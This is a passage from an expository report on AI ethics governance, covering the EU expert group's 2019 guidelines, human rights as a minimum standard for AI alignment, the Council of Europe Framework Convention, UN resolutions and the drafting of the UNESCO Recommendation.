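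In a footnote on levels of machine autonomy, the group suggested that a utility function could model ethical behaviour at one level and a duty-based model could do so at the next. This is another parallel with Gabriel, who later argued that training methods suit some moral theories better than others. The footnote appeared more than a year before his article, so he cannot have been the source.

### The final text of April 2019

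The group presented its final guidelines on 8 April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on the draft, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). In the final version, the group reduced the draft's five principles to four.

| Medical ethics | Draft, December 2018 | Final guidelines, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Beneficence ("do good") | No longer a principle |
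| Non-maleficence | Non-maleficence ("do no harm") | Prevention of harm |
| Autonomy | Autonomy ("preserve human agency") | Respect for human autonomy |
| Justice | Justice ("be fair") | Fairness |
| No equivalent | Explicability ("operate transparently") | Explicability |

Smuha names beneficence as one of the most controversial points in the group, but does not report the arguments. It was probably controversial partly because it was the hardest principle to derive from rights law. The Charter forbids certain treatment and entitles people to particular things, such as education and legal aid, but nobody has a general right to have others do them good. A duty to benefit others also suits a doctor treating a patient better than a bank assessing a loan applicant. Part of the idea survived in "societal and environmental well-being", one of seven requirements that are more concrete than the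 principles and that replaced the ten in the draft.

Commenters had also complained that the draft mixed up ethics and law. The group had a small legal task force review the text, and the final version separates "lawful" AI from "ethical" AI, which the draft had treated as a single component. This makes the guidelines clearer but weakens the claim that the principles simply follow from the law.

The most substantial addition covers conflicts between principles, which the draft had "no set way" of handling. According to Smuha, the final guidelines state that some rights, such as dignity, are absolute and may not be balanced against other goods. They add that developers should not proceed with a system in its current form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. A bank that could explain its scores only by using a less accurate model would still have to weigh explanation against accuracy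 itself, since neither is an absolute right.

### Red lines and "ethics washing"

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, objected publicly to the final text. In slides from a March 2019 talk, available on the European Parliament website, he divided the 52 members into 23 from companies, 19 academics and 10 from civil society, and noted that only four of the 52 were philosophers. *No red lines*, by the journalists Klöver and Fanta, also counts four experts in ethics, but it puts industry's share at 26, half the group, by including lobbying associations.

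According to Metzinger, the group asked him and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. After several workshops, they proposed ruling out research on autonomous weapons, scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that pass themselves off as human. Industry representatives then pressed for the phrase "red lines" to be removed, and it was, along with the word "non-negotiable". Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC gave Klöver and Fanta much the same account. She named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby Digitaleurope, as a leading figure in the removal. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

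Two members from different backgrounds thus agree on who removed the phrase. It is less clear how much substance the guidelines lost. The December draft had already listed all four subjects as "critical concerns" on which members disagreed, and Smuha reports that the final version still lists such concerns. Metzinger told the journalists that no non-negotiable principles remained, which is too strong given the passage on absolute rights. His complaint does hold for particular uses of AI, because the guidelines leave each company to decide whether its product violates dignity, whereas a ban on citizen scoring would have clearly ruled out that use.

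Metzinger called the process "ethics washing", which the European Parliament slides define as cultivating ethical debate in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He was even harsher in an April 2019 op-ed, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, where he dismissed "trustworthy AI" as "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy. The group had tried to answer this objection by explaining that the term covers both a system and the people and processes around it. In the same op-ed, Metzinger still judged the guidelines the best in the world on their subject. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Häggström, 2019) quotes a passage that calls their legal basis "excellent" and the choice of principles "at least acceptable". Metzinger objected to the guidelines' lack of detail and legal force.

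There is some evidence that the guidelines delayed regulation. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared finishing the guidelines late. But in its policy recommendations of 26 June 2019, the group urged the EU to explore binding rules on the critical concerns, according to Smuha. The AI Act of 2024, which exempts military systems, then banned social scoring, restricted police use of live facial recognition in public places, and required chatbots to disclose that they are machines. If companies hoped that the guidelines would replace regulation, that did not happen, though the companies may have gained some time.

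The ethicists' influence is also in dispute. In April 2020 Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, reviewed the Commission's White Paper on AI, its first outline of legislation, in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background). They complained that the Commission had not waited for the group's final results, and concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". The European Commission describes the same White Paper as "largely inspired" by the group's work. Both can be right, since the Commission adopted the group's vocabulary but dropped many of its proposals. The two philosophers accept that the Commission kept the ideal of trustworthiness.

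### A section that became a footnote

The short section on long-term concerns was the part of the draft closest to alignment research. It covered artificial consciousness, machines that make their own moral judgements, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI not confined to one field. The High-Level Expert Group warned in a footnote that a self-improving AGI "might lose alignment with human values" even if its designers had built those values in carefully. This is the technical part of the alignment problem. The group thought such systems were very distant and described all existing AI as domain-specific, which is no longer true.

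Smuha recalls that members argued about this section until the last hour of their last meeting. In the final text, it was reduced to a footnote recording that some members see AGI and artificial consciousness as possible long-term risks, while many others think them unrealistic. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who worked with Metzinger on some passages, says that none of their joint writing remained.

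Industry does not seem to have been the main cause here. Klöver and Fanta report that Floridi and Dignum threatened to leave the group if the section stayed, but quote neither. Smuha confirms that opinions on AGI often cut across the stakeholder groups. In *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*, Floridi (2019) welcomed the guidelines as a "clear benchmark" for responsible development. He also disclosed there that Google Europe, another member of the group, had funded some of his research. That is a real conflict of interest, but his scepticism predates the group. In a 2016 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, he called true AI logically possible but "utterly implausible".

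The experts considered an alignment problem stated in the field's own vocabulary, but moved it to a footnote. Two of the people who reportedly insisted on this had helped supply the principles that remained in the guidelines. The philosophers who successfully influenced the guidelines worked in applied ethics and regarded the alignment researchers' main worry as a distraction.

### Medical principles without a medical profession

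Brent Mittelstadt made the best-known objection to borrowing from medicine in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). He argued that AI development lacks the conditions that make the four principles work in medicine: a shared aim and a duty to put the client's interests first, a long professional history with settled norms, tested methods for turning principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability.

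The plumber's dealings with her doctor and her bank support this. Her doctor is supposed to put her health first, learned from older doctors what that involves, and can lose the right to practise. The engineer who built the scoring system works for the bank or its supplier, and has probably never met a loan applicant through that work. If the engineer ignores the principle of autonomy, no professional body will hold a hearing. The plumber may have a claim against the bank, but she would first have to find out that something had gone wrong.

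Floridi and colleagues had defended the comparison between bioethics and digital ethics by arguing that both deal with new kinds of agents, patients and environments. This similarity in subject matter does not answer Mittelstadt's concern about what makes people follow the principles.

A better reply is that medicine did not always have these institutions, and in research ethics many of them came about through scandal and legislation. For forty years, until 1972, US government doctors at Tuskegee withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis to study the disease. Congress passed a law on research ethics in 1974, and Beauchamp and Childress published their book in 1979. AI might acquire its own institutions in a similar way. On this view, Mittelstadt's main claim that principles alone are not enough still holds, but it no longer suggests that borrowing them was a mistake.

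The expert group tried to fill some of these gaps. To provide methods, it wrote a list of practical questions, which organisations tested in the second half of 2019, and it published a revised checklist in July 2020. But the bank would use this checklist to assess itself. To help build a profession, the group proposed 720 university chairs in AI ethics, one for every major European university. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh complain in Tagesspiegel Background that the Commission ignored the idea. The chairs would have given AI many more ethicists, but they would not have created a way to bar an engineer from practising.

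### Recital 27 of the AI Act

In the end the EU relied on legislation. Recital 27, in the preamble to the AI Act, cites the 2019 guidelines and their "seven non-binding ethical principles". These are the guidelines' seven requirements, from human oversight to accountability, renamed as principles. The recital does not list the guidelines' four higher-level principles, although it mentions personal autonomy and dignity in explaining human oversight. It encourages developers to build the seven renamed principles into their systems where possible, and treats them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not themselves create duties.

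Several of the seven also have binding counterparts in the Act's articles on high-risk systems, including human oversight, data governance and transparency. Credit scoring of individuals counts as high-risk. Once those rules apply, the plumber will be able to ask the bank to explain the system's role in refusing her a loan, and the bank will have to assign trained people to oversee the system. The Act does not require the bank to ask for her consent, the value that the group's own example ended with.

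## Human rights as a minimum standard

The EU's expert group tried to derive its ethics principles from human rights. A government or developer could instead use the rights themselves as a minimum standard that AI must always meet, whatever else it aims at. An AI maths tutor that met this standard would not turn away Catholic pupils or sell what children confided about their families. The standard would leave open whether the tutor should be strict or encouraging, and whether a quick pupil should move on to algebra or help the others.

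A full account of what AI should do would answer those questions too. Gabriel makes a similar distinction between minimalist and maximalist alignment. Minimalists want to align AI with some plausible scheme of human values and avoid unsafe outcomes, while maximalists want to align it with the best scheme for a whole society or the world. He thinks people may eventually need more than the minimum, because a safe and reliable system could still be far from what is best.

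In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, Prabhakaran, Mitchell, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) propose human rights as a minimum standard for AI. They hold that respect for rights is "necessary but not sufficient" for ethical AI. They concede to critics such as the historian Samuel Moyn that the language of rights may miss some collective goods and questions of distributive justice, and they accept that non-human life matters too. This is a large concession, because a company could respect everyone's rights while its owners kept nearly all the wealth that its AI produced.

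### An argument from moral disagreement

Gabriel's case for aligning AI with human rights has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People reasonably disagree about morality, and argument is unlikely to end the disagreement.
2. Building AI on one moral theory would impose it on people who reject it, which can become a form of domination.
3. People in many traditions accept human rights, each for reasons of their own.
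4. Developers can therefore align AI with human rights without dominating anyone.

The first premise comes from Rawls. Gabriel does not rule out that advanced AI will one day discover the true moral theory, but he points out that the discoverers would still have to convince everyone else. Mathematicians can check a machine's proof line by line, but a Catholic who heard an impressive argument for utilitarianism could reasonably keep trusting her church. Gabriel also considers having people divide their confidence among several moral theories and act on the mixture. This has the same weakness, because other people will divide their confidence differently.

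An obvious objection to the second premise is that human rights are also imposed on people who reject them. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights requires the free consent of both spouses to a marriage. If a father believes he should choose his daughter's husband, an AI assistant that helps her refuse the match imposes that rule on him. Rawls's followers answer that a fair standard has to accommodate only reasonable views, and that reasonable people regard one another as free and equal. This makes the argument somewhat circular, because anyone who already regards everyone as free and equal has accepted much of what human rights protect. The argument will not persuade the father, but it can still show a utilitarian and a devout believer that they share a standard. Deferring to the father would not avoid domination either, because the assistant would then leave his daughter dominated instead.

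### Support across cultures

The third premise needs the most evidence. Gabriel observes that some people value human rights because they hold life sacred, others because they see a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights have a good record of promoting welfare. He cites the philosopher Joshua Cohen, who found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. If people do agree on human rights for such different reasons, there is an overlapping consensus on them.

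A society could rely on its own principles of justice instead of human rights, as Americans did when they criticised algorithms that recommend parole. Gabriel argues for a wider standard because some societies' principles permit oppression, decent principles from different societies can still conflict, and AI may cross borders as easily as the internet does.

Critics object that human rights are themselves a local idea, which the West developed and exported. Prabhakaran and colleagues answer two versions of this objection. One comes from relativists, who hold that moral norms vary between cultures, so nobody should impose Western ideas of rights elsewhere. The reply draws on the political scientist Jack Donnelly, who argues that human rights have a "relative universality". On this view, modern states and markets threaten people's dignity in much the same ways everywhere, and rights are a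 minimal response that each culture can add to and apply in its own way.

Other critics see human rights as a tool of imperialism. Prabhakaran and colleagues grant that Western states and campaign groups have sometimes used rights strategically, but note that the drafters of the Universal Declaration included representatives of China, Chile, Lebanon and India, and that many more countries helped shape the two human-rights covenants of 1966. Anti-colonial movements also used human rights to resist outside rule.

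This history answers the charge of imperialism fairly well, though not completely. The General Assembly adopted the declaration in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions, but most of Africa was still under colonial rule and had no vote. The evidence that people now agree on these rights is weaker. When a scholar finds a justification for rights in Confucian thought, it shows only that Confucians could accept them. A government's signature shows even less about what its people believe. Large opinion surveys would be better evidence. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite one, the World Values Survey, but they use it to illustrate how widely moral beliefs vary.

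Agreement on rights also has to extend to AI. Gabriel looked at whether the many codes of AI ethics already showed such agreement. He cites a review of 84 documents by Anna Jobin and others, who found convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. They also found that companies had written the largest share of the documents, that Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were poorly represented, and that the codes differed on what the shared words meant. Gabriel concluded that it may be premature to speak of an overlapping consensus on AI alignment. (He also credits the OECD with four principles that in fact come from the EU's expert group, an easy mistake when the lists are so alike.)

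Participation was still very uneven four years later. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the UN's expert AI Advisory Body, counts the countries in seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118, mostly in the global South, had joined none. Human rights have much wider formal support than any of these initiatives, which is a good reason to start from them even if the consensus is incomplete.

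### Negative and positive rights

People who accept human rights may still disagree about which ones AI should uphold. Negative rights protect a person from treatment such as torture or discrimination, while positive rights entitle a person to things such as schooling or medical care. Gabriel sees a trade-off between them. Negative rights have wide support but give little guidance on which goals to pursue, whereas positive rights give designers richer goals but have much less support in practice.

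Treaty ratifications only partly support Gabriel's view. About as many states have ratified the 1966 covenant on economic, social and cultural rights as the 1966 covenant on civil and political rights. China has ratified only the first, and the United States only the second. Governments therefore differ over which rights they prefer, with no general preference for negative ones. What states do in practice supports him better, because schools and hospitals cost money and the first covenant lets states provide them gradually, as resources allow.

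Prabhakaran and colleagues use the right to health to show what a positive right would add. Everyone is entitled to the "highest attainable standard" of health, and what a country can attain depends on its wealth and technology. If AI can cheaply detect diabetic eye disease where there are too few doctors, as it has begun to do in India, the attainable standard rises. The right to health may then become partly a right to use AI services. On this view, a health ministry that changed nothing could fall below the minimum because a better tool had become affordable. They also warn against expecting technology to fix everything, since the obstacles to people's rights are often political.

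One way to ease Gabriel's trade-off is to let the minimum standard depend on a system's role. No AI system should take part in torture or unlawful discrimination, whatever its role. A chess program does not need to improve anyone's health, but a system that a public hospital uses to set waiting lists helps carry out the state's duty to provide care, so positive rights are relevant to its design.

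### Duties written for states

Human rights were written mainly with governments in mind, so they are awkward as instructions for a machine. The right to a fair trial requires a court to let the accused question witnesses, but it offers little guidance on how a chatbot should discuss a suspect. Gabriel considers the philosopher Henry Shue's view that rights are social guarantees against "standard threats". These threats change over time, so AI could create new ones, and people might then have claims they never needed to make against a state. Shue's view explains how human rights can cover new kinds of harm, but it does not settle who has to prevent them.

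Prabhakaran and colleagues give a more practical answer by dividing the duties. States have the main duty, individuals must not violate others' rights, and companies have responsibilities under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The Guiding Principles have three parts: the state's duty to protect people from abuses by companies, companies' responsibility to respect human rights, and victims' access to a remedy.

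A company has a responsibility to find out how its activities might harm people's rights, prevent or reduce the harm, and check whether its measures worked. This responsibility applies even in a country whose government neglects its own duties. For example, a firm that sells software for screening job applicants should test before release whether the software marks down older people or those with foreign names. If it does, the firm should correct the fault even where no local law requires this.

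The Guiding Principles are soft law, so a firm that ignores them may face only bad publicity. They also apply to the company's conduct, so a developer still has to work out what the software should do. Even so, they answer the objection about states reasonably well for AI that companies build and sell, because a machine does not need legal duties of its own if the people responsible for it have them.

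### Rights that already bind states

A state that has ratified a human-rights treaty must respect the rights in it whether it decides a case with a clerk or with software. This obligation comes from the state's consent, so governments do not need Gabriel's argument that human rights are supported by an overlapping consensus among people with different moral views, such as Confucians and utilitarians.

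This makes the legal route simpler but narrower. Consent binds only the states that gave it, and they can often withdraw it. Consent also does not show that the rights are morally sound. Prabhakaran and colleagues write that the Universal Declaration and the two covenants now belong to customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. That is true of some rights, such as freedom from torture and slavery, but lawyers dispute it for many others.

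The Framework Convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature is based on human rights law. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe says the treaty is meant to apply existing obligations to AI, not to create new human rights. It chose this basis before Gabriel's article appeared. In September 2019, four months before DeepMind published its summary of the article, the organisation's ministers set up a committee to study a legal framework for AI based on the Council of Europe's own standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

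Research on fairness in AI is also unlikely to be a source. Prabhakaran and colleagues surveyed 138 papers and abstracts from the 2019 and 2020 meetings of the field's main conference, and found only one paper and two tutorials that engaged with human-rights scholarship. They wrote partly to close a gap between researchers and the campaigners, international officials and others who already used human rights to discuss AI.

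### What the Framework Convention requires

Article 22 allows states to protect people more than the treaty requires. The treaty is therefore a minimum standard in the strict sense, although the minimum applies to what states do. The central duty, in article 4, is to keep activities involving AI consistent with human-rights obligations in international and domestic law. Other articles add duties on dignity and autonomy, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability.

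The most concrete duties concern remedies and risk. States must ensure that relevant information about a system is documented. People affected by the system must get enough of this information to contest decisions it made or substantially informed, and must be able to complain to an authority. States must also assess risks to rights repeatedly over a system's life, listen where appropriate to people whose rights are at stake, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

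The treaty covers public authorities and private firms acting on their behalf, so an agency can't avoid it by hiring a contractor. Norway and the EU have declared that they will also apply the treaty's principles to other private firms.

Drafts from 2022 and early 2023 went further, covering private companies directly and giving individuals specific rights, such as a right to have a human review a decision. Negotiators had removed both by July 2023. The final wording leaves states a good deal of room. They may "adopt or maintain" measures, so they can rely on existing laws, and they need to provide remedies only as far as their other international obligations require. According to the explanatory report, each state decides how to balance competing interests.

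SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law as saying that the treaty's principles and duties are "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that they raise serious doubts about their legal certainty and enforcement. The text gives good grounds for these doubts. The treaty creates no new court to hear complaints. States report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, set up their own independent oversight bodies, and settle disputes with one another by negotiation or other peaceful means. People in the Council of Europe's member states can still take many rights claims to the European Court of Human Rights, but those in Canada or Japan cannot.

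Critics have also attacked the exception for national security. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls it a "blanket exemption", but misquotes the clause as covering "national interests". The clause covers only national security interests, on the understanding that states will still comply with international human-rights law. A government that used AI to spy on journalists could therefore be exempt from the treaty's requirements on documents and complaints, but would still have to respect the journalists' privacy. Without those documents and complaints, however, the journalists may never learn of the spying.

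On 23 October 2026 the treaty was still not in force and only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The 21 signatories are 15 Council of Europe member states, the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The older treaties still bind their parties despite the delay.

### The United Nations on AI and rights

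Some UN texts have wider backing but less legal force. On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265 without a vote, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. It called on states not to use AI systems that cannot comply with human-rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. It also affirmed that people have the same rights online as offline, including throughout the life of an AI system. The resolution is not legally binding and does not cover military AI.

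The resolution's first test, whether a system can be operated lawfully, is easy to pass. A face-recognition system that police use to track protesters would pass because it could also unlock its owner's phone. Much therefore depends on the second test, whether a system poses an "undue" risk, but the resolution does not define "undue". The resolution shows that governments will accept human rights as a general limit on AI, but it is weaker evidence that they agree on which systems exceed that limit.

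UN officials and advisers have taken the same position. In a white paper (United Nations, 2024), an inter-agency working group with members from more than 40 UN bodies held that AI governance must start from international law, including human-rights law. The group also recommended more technical guidance on how to use existing instruments, which implies that engineers cannot work out what to do from treaties alone. The UN AI Advisory Body treated human-rights law as already applicable to AI and made it part of one of its five guiding principles. Unlike Gabriel, neither group argued from moral disagreement.

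The advisory body also proposed an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue that would promote the "respect, protection and fulfilment of all human rights". In human-rights law, the duty to fulfil a right includes providing things like health care, so the body was asking for more than negative rights.

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a 40-member panel in August 2025. It included human rights among the topics for the Dialogue and scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026. The panel's task is to summarise research without prescribing policy. It can report, for example, that a kind of system harms people's privacy, but its mandate leaves the response to governments.

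### The minimum in the benefits office

Whether the benefits agency's assistant meets the minimum standard can depend on which rights the standard includes. The agency's officials want the assistant to discourage claims, and a tenant who qualifies for housing support asks whether to apply. If the standard includes only negative rights, the assistant probably meets it by listing the required documents and the penalties for false claims. It has coerced nobody, and a discouraging emphasis on penalties is hard to class as a violation.

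The result changes if the minimum includes the right to social security, which is in the Universal Declaration and the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights. An agency that steers eligible people away is then withholding something the state has a duty to provide. This reading fits the case much better, because the tenant's complaint is that the help never came. It requires siding with positive rights in a dispute that Gabriel left open, but a government that has ratified the covenant has already done so.

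If the Framework Convention were in force and the state had joined it, the treaty would apply to the agency as a public authority. Its rules on remedies would be of limited help to the tenant, because they mostly concern decisions that a person can contest, and a tenant who gives up before applying never receives a decision. The treaty also provides, where appropriate, for people to contest the use of the system itself, but the tenant would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

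The duty to monitor risks is more useful here. Somebody could compare claims from before and after the assistant was introduced and check whether eligible people had stopped applying. The agency would be a poor choice to do this because it wanted fewer claims and might count the drop as a success. An independent oversight body, which the treaty also requires, would have more reason to ask who had stopped claiming.

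Two AI assistants could both meet the minimum standard set by human rights and still differ greatly. One might state a tenant's entitlement correctly and stop there, while the other might also help fill in the form and mention a heating grant that the tenant had not heard of. Human rights do not require this extra help, though most tenants would prefer to have it.

### A deaf patient's complaint

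Rights can also conflict with one another. Suppose a deaf woman asks an AI writing assistant to draft a post for a local online forum. She wants to name a surgeon who, she says, refused to call an interpreter and operated before she understood what he was going to remove. The assistant cannot check her story.

Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest starting with the people whose rights are at risk, and they use the moderation of online posts as a worked example.

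| Person | Rights in the Universal Declaration |
|---|---|
| The patient | Freedom of expression; freedom from discrimination |
| The surgeon | Protection of privacy, honour and reputation |
| The forum's readers | Freedom to receive information |
| Human moderators | Just and favourable conditions of work |

The table leaves out the company that runs the forum, which has a stake in the outcome but whose human rights are not at risk. The table is useful because a developer worried about lawsuits might think only of the surgeon and forget other deaf patients who are choosing a hospital. However, it does not rank the rights, and the four researchers do not offer their method as a blueprint for deciding such cases.

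Under human-rights law, a state may restrict speech to protect someone's reputation, but only if the restriction has a basis in law and is no wider than necessary. If the assistant followed a similar rule, it would not refuse the request outright, because it could protect the surgeon in milder ways. It could present the events as the patient's own account, leave out claims about things she did not witness, and tell her how to complain to the hospital.

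A more cautious developer might have the assistant leave out the surgeon's name, which would protect him better but make the post much less useful to other patients. Either policy seems defensible under human-rights law, which rules out only the extremes, such as inventing further accusations or refusing to help with any complaint about a doctor. When rights conflict, the minimum standard therefore still excludes some answers, but it leaves a range of acceptable ones, and somebody has to choose among them.

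A sceptic could object that this test was made for governments, and that an assistant's refusal doesn't censor the patient because she can write the post herself. This is fair if the assistant is one among many, but less convincing if most people write with the help of a few assistants that all follow the same policy. Writing without help may also be hard for someone whose first language is a sign language.

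The forum's automatic filter raises a separate problem. Prabhakaran and colleagues report that Perspective API, a widely used moderation tool, gave the sentence "I am a person" a toxicity score of 0.08 and "I am a deaf person" a score of 0.44. A filter like that would be more likely to remove the patient's post because it mentioned her deafness. Nobody's rights justify this, since the higher score does nothing to protect the surgeon's reputation. The minimum standard therefore clearly requires the forum to correct the filter or stop using it.

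Sending flagged posts to human moderators would only partly help, because people tend to go along with a machine's judgement. The moderators also have rights, and the forum would have to protect them from the strain of reading abuse all day.

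## Dignity, ecosystems and interconnected societies in the UNESCO Recommendation

The Recommendation that UNESCO's 193 member states adopted in November 2021 starts from human rights, but it adds ecosystems and the bonds between people to the things that AI should respect. A minimum standard made only of human rights would protect a river mainly for the sake of those who use it, because human rights belong to people.

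### Values above principles

UNESCO divides its norms into four values and ten principles. The values are "motivating ideals" for policy and law, and the principles "unpack" them so that officials can apply them. For example, the value of flourishing ecosystems supports a principle of sustainability, which calls for continuous assessment of AI's environmental effects. The other principles cover proportionality, safety, fairness, privacy, human oversight, transparency, accountability, public literacy and governance. Van de Poel's example of laying hens also places values above more specific norms, whereas the EU expert group's draft put values below principles.

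The four values are:

- *human rights and dignity*: AI should harm or subordinate no person and no community, and should improve people's quality of life;
- *flourishing ecosystems*: everyone involved in AI must obey environmental law, and should cut its carbon footprint and prevent unsustainable use of natural resources;
- *diversity and inclusiveness*: all groups should be able to take part in AI's development, and AI should not narrow people's choice of how to live, including the choice not to use it;
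- *peaceful, just and interconnected societies* ("interconnectedness" for short): AI should not set people against one another or threaten their coexistence with other living beings.

The Recommendation's value of human rights and dignity mostly restates existing law, though its protection of whole communities is a little unusual. The value of diversity and inclusiveness extends the ban on discrimination. The ecosystem value clearly goes further than rights. The UN General Assembly recognised a human right to a healthy environment in July 2022, but that right belongs to people, and a remote marsh could probably dry out without violating it. The value of interconnectedness goes further still, because it concerns relationships, while most human rights belong to individuals.

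### A dam and two sites

Suppose an energy ministry asks an AI system to plan a dam, and the system finds two possible sites. A dam at the upper site would flood a village of 600 people. A dam at the lower site would flood no homes, but it would flood a marsh where cranes breed.

If human rights are the only standard, the lower site is clearly the better choice, because the villagers have rights to their homes and the cranes have none. The ecosystem value gives the ministry a reason to look for alternatives, such as a smaller dam or solar power. If there are no alternatives, the villagers still have the stronger case. The Recommendation applies the usual tests of human-rights law to any limit on a right, but has no equally strict test for damage to a marsh.

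The value of diversity and inclusiveness affects how the ministry learns what the villagers would lose. If many of them speak a minority language and have no internet connection, the system's data will contain very little about them, so the ministry should go to the village and ask them.

Interconnectedness matters most if the ministry prefers the upper site. The system could estimate the lowest price each household would take and send each one a confidential offer. Each family signs willingly for a decent sum, so it is hard to name a right the ministry has violated. But neighbours begin to suspect one another of selling, and the village ends up scattered across three towns. The plan would "divide and turn individuals and groups against each other", which UNESCO wants AI not to do.

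A single offer to the whole village would fit the value better, but the majority could then stop a family from leaving even if it badly wanted to. The value also protects "freedom and autonomous decision-making", so it does not settle how much say the village should have over that family.

In any case, a human, not the system, must make the final choice of site. UNESCO requires "final human determination" where a decision's effects are irreversible or hard to reverse, and this includes flooding a valley.

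### COMEST, the expert group and the agencies

The Recommendation grew out of work by the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST), a body of independent experts that has advised UNESCO since 1998. In November 2019, UNESCO's member states decided to prepare a recommendation, with COMEST's *Preliminary Study on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) as the technical basis for their decision.

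The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek chaired COMEST for much of this time, from 2019 to 2021, according to the University of Twente's page *UNESCO World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology*. He is known for arguing that technologies shape how people perceive the world and make choices. In a conference transcript from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, he said the study began with the notion of AI as "a technology of the mind". The opening lines of the Recommendation still mention AI's effects on "the human mind".

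The Recommendation's preamble also repeats the phrase "endogenous cultures, values and knowledge" from the COMEST study. COMEST wanted African countries to draw on these in their AI policies, while the preamble uses the phrase about developing economies generally.

In March 2020 UNESCO's Director-General appointed 24 experts, chosen for regional balance, to write the text. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher of science at the University of Pretoria, chaired the group. The group started from UNESCO's background paper *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), which proposed a structure and collected principles from dozens of other documents, including COMEST's study.

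The group finished a first version in about six weeks and revised it that summer after a large public consultation. UN agencies also sent a joint contribution in July. According to the UN System Chief Executives Board's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group*, UNESCO led the drafting, with the UN human-rights office, the International Labour Organization, UNICEF, UN Women and others.

Governments then took over the draft. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records that 48 member states commented in writing and 102 took part in online talks between April and June 2021. In one three-week period, they considered more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs.

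Philosophers chaired both COMEST and the drafting group, so they had far more influence here than in the OECD's expert group, where no member was listed as holding a philosophy post. However, they worked in the philosophy of technology and the philosophy of science, and governments made the final decisions.

### From three values to four

The background paper of April 2020 suggested three "foundational values": human rights, leaving no one behind, and protection of the environment. The experts raised the number to six in UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), dated 15 May. By September they had cut it to four, in UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Governments changed the wording but kept four values in UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021),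 which they agreed on 25 June 2021.

| Date | Values | How people are connected |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Human rights; leaving no one behind; environment | No separate value |
| May 2020 | Dignity; human rights; leaving no one behind; "living in harmony"; trustworthiness; environment | Everyone belongs to a whole that is "diminished when others are diminished" |
| September 2020 | Dignity and rights; ecosystems; diversity and inclusiveness; "living in harmony and peace" | Adds an "uncalculated bond of solidarity" |
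| June 2021 | Rights and dignity; ecosystems; diversity and inclusiveness; peaceful, just and interconnected societies | The whole "thrives when all its constituent parts are enabled to thrive" |
| November 2021 | As in June | As in June |

In September 2020, UNESCO's experts reclassified trustworthiness from a value to an outcome of following the principles. This was sensible because its worth depends on the other values. People value a trustworthy dam-planning system, for example, because it protects homes and marshes.

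In 2021 the text became more definite about what AI must not do. The September draft reserved the final decision for humans only in matters of life and death, which might not have covered the dam. The June text added irreversible decisions. It also ruled out using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, the kind of red line that the EU expert group had refused to draw. It described conflicts between values more mildly, changing "inevitable trade-offs" to possible "tensions".

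Another deletion narrowed the protection against discrimination. Both 2020 drafts named sexual orientation among the characteristics that do not affect a person's dignity, and the September draft added gender identity. The June text names neither, although its list ends with "any other grounds". UNESCO reports long arguments over the list but does not identify who wanted the two terms removed. Russia may have been among them, since it objected elsewhere to the phrase "gender diversity", saying that not all countries recognise the concept.

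The record does name the states behind some other changes. Russia had the words "on a voluntary basis" added, which several governments thought unnecessary because the text was not binding. Iran secured a reference to the UN Charter in the preamble. Iran and Russia tried and failed to delete a mention of the "precedence of human rights". Japan accepted a clause denying AI systems legal personality, but put on record that the question might become relevant later.

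### Law above ethics

The most important change for human rights was in the preamble. The May 2020 version welcomed the application of existing international law "if this application is in line with ethical frameworks". Read literally, this wording subordinated international law to ethics, so a government could have argued that its own ethical framework excused it from a treaty.

The experts dropped that condition in September but still distinguished ethics from law and human rights. They thought ethical values could "powerfully shape" legal norms and fill gaps where the law was unclear or had not caught up.

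Some governments found even this too strong, fearing readers would conclude that human rights were no longer adequate and that ethics should replace them. The chair of the expert group, who is unnamed in the record, assured them that nobody intended to replace the law. Governments still insisted that human-rights law be clearly placed at the top. In the final text, ethical values merely "can help develop and implement" policy and legal norms, and ethical standards must fully respect international law.

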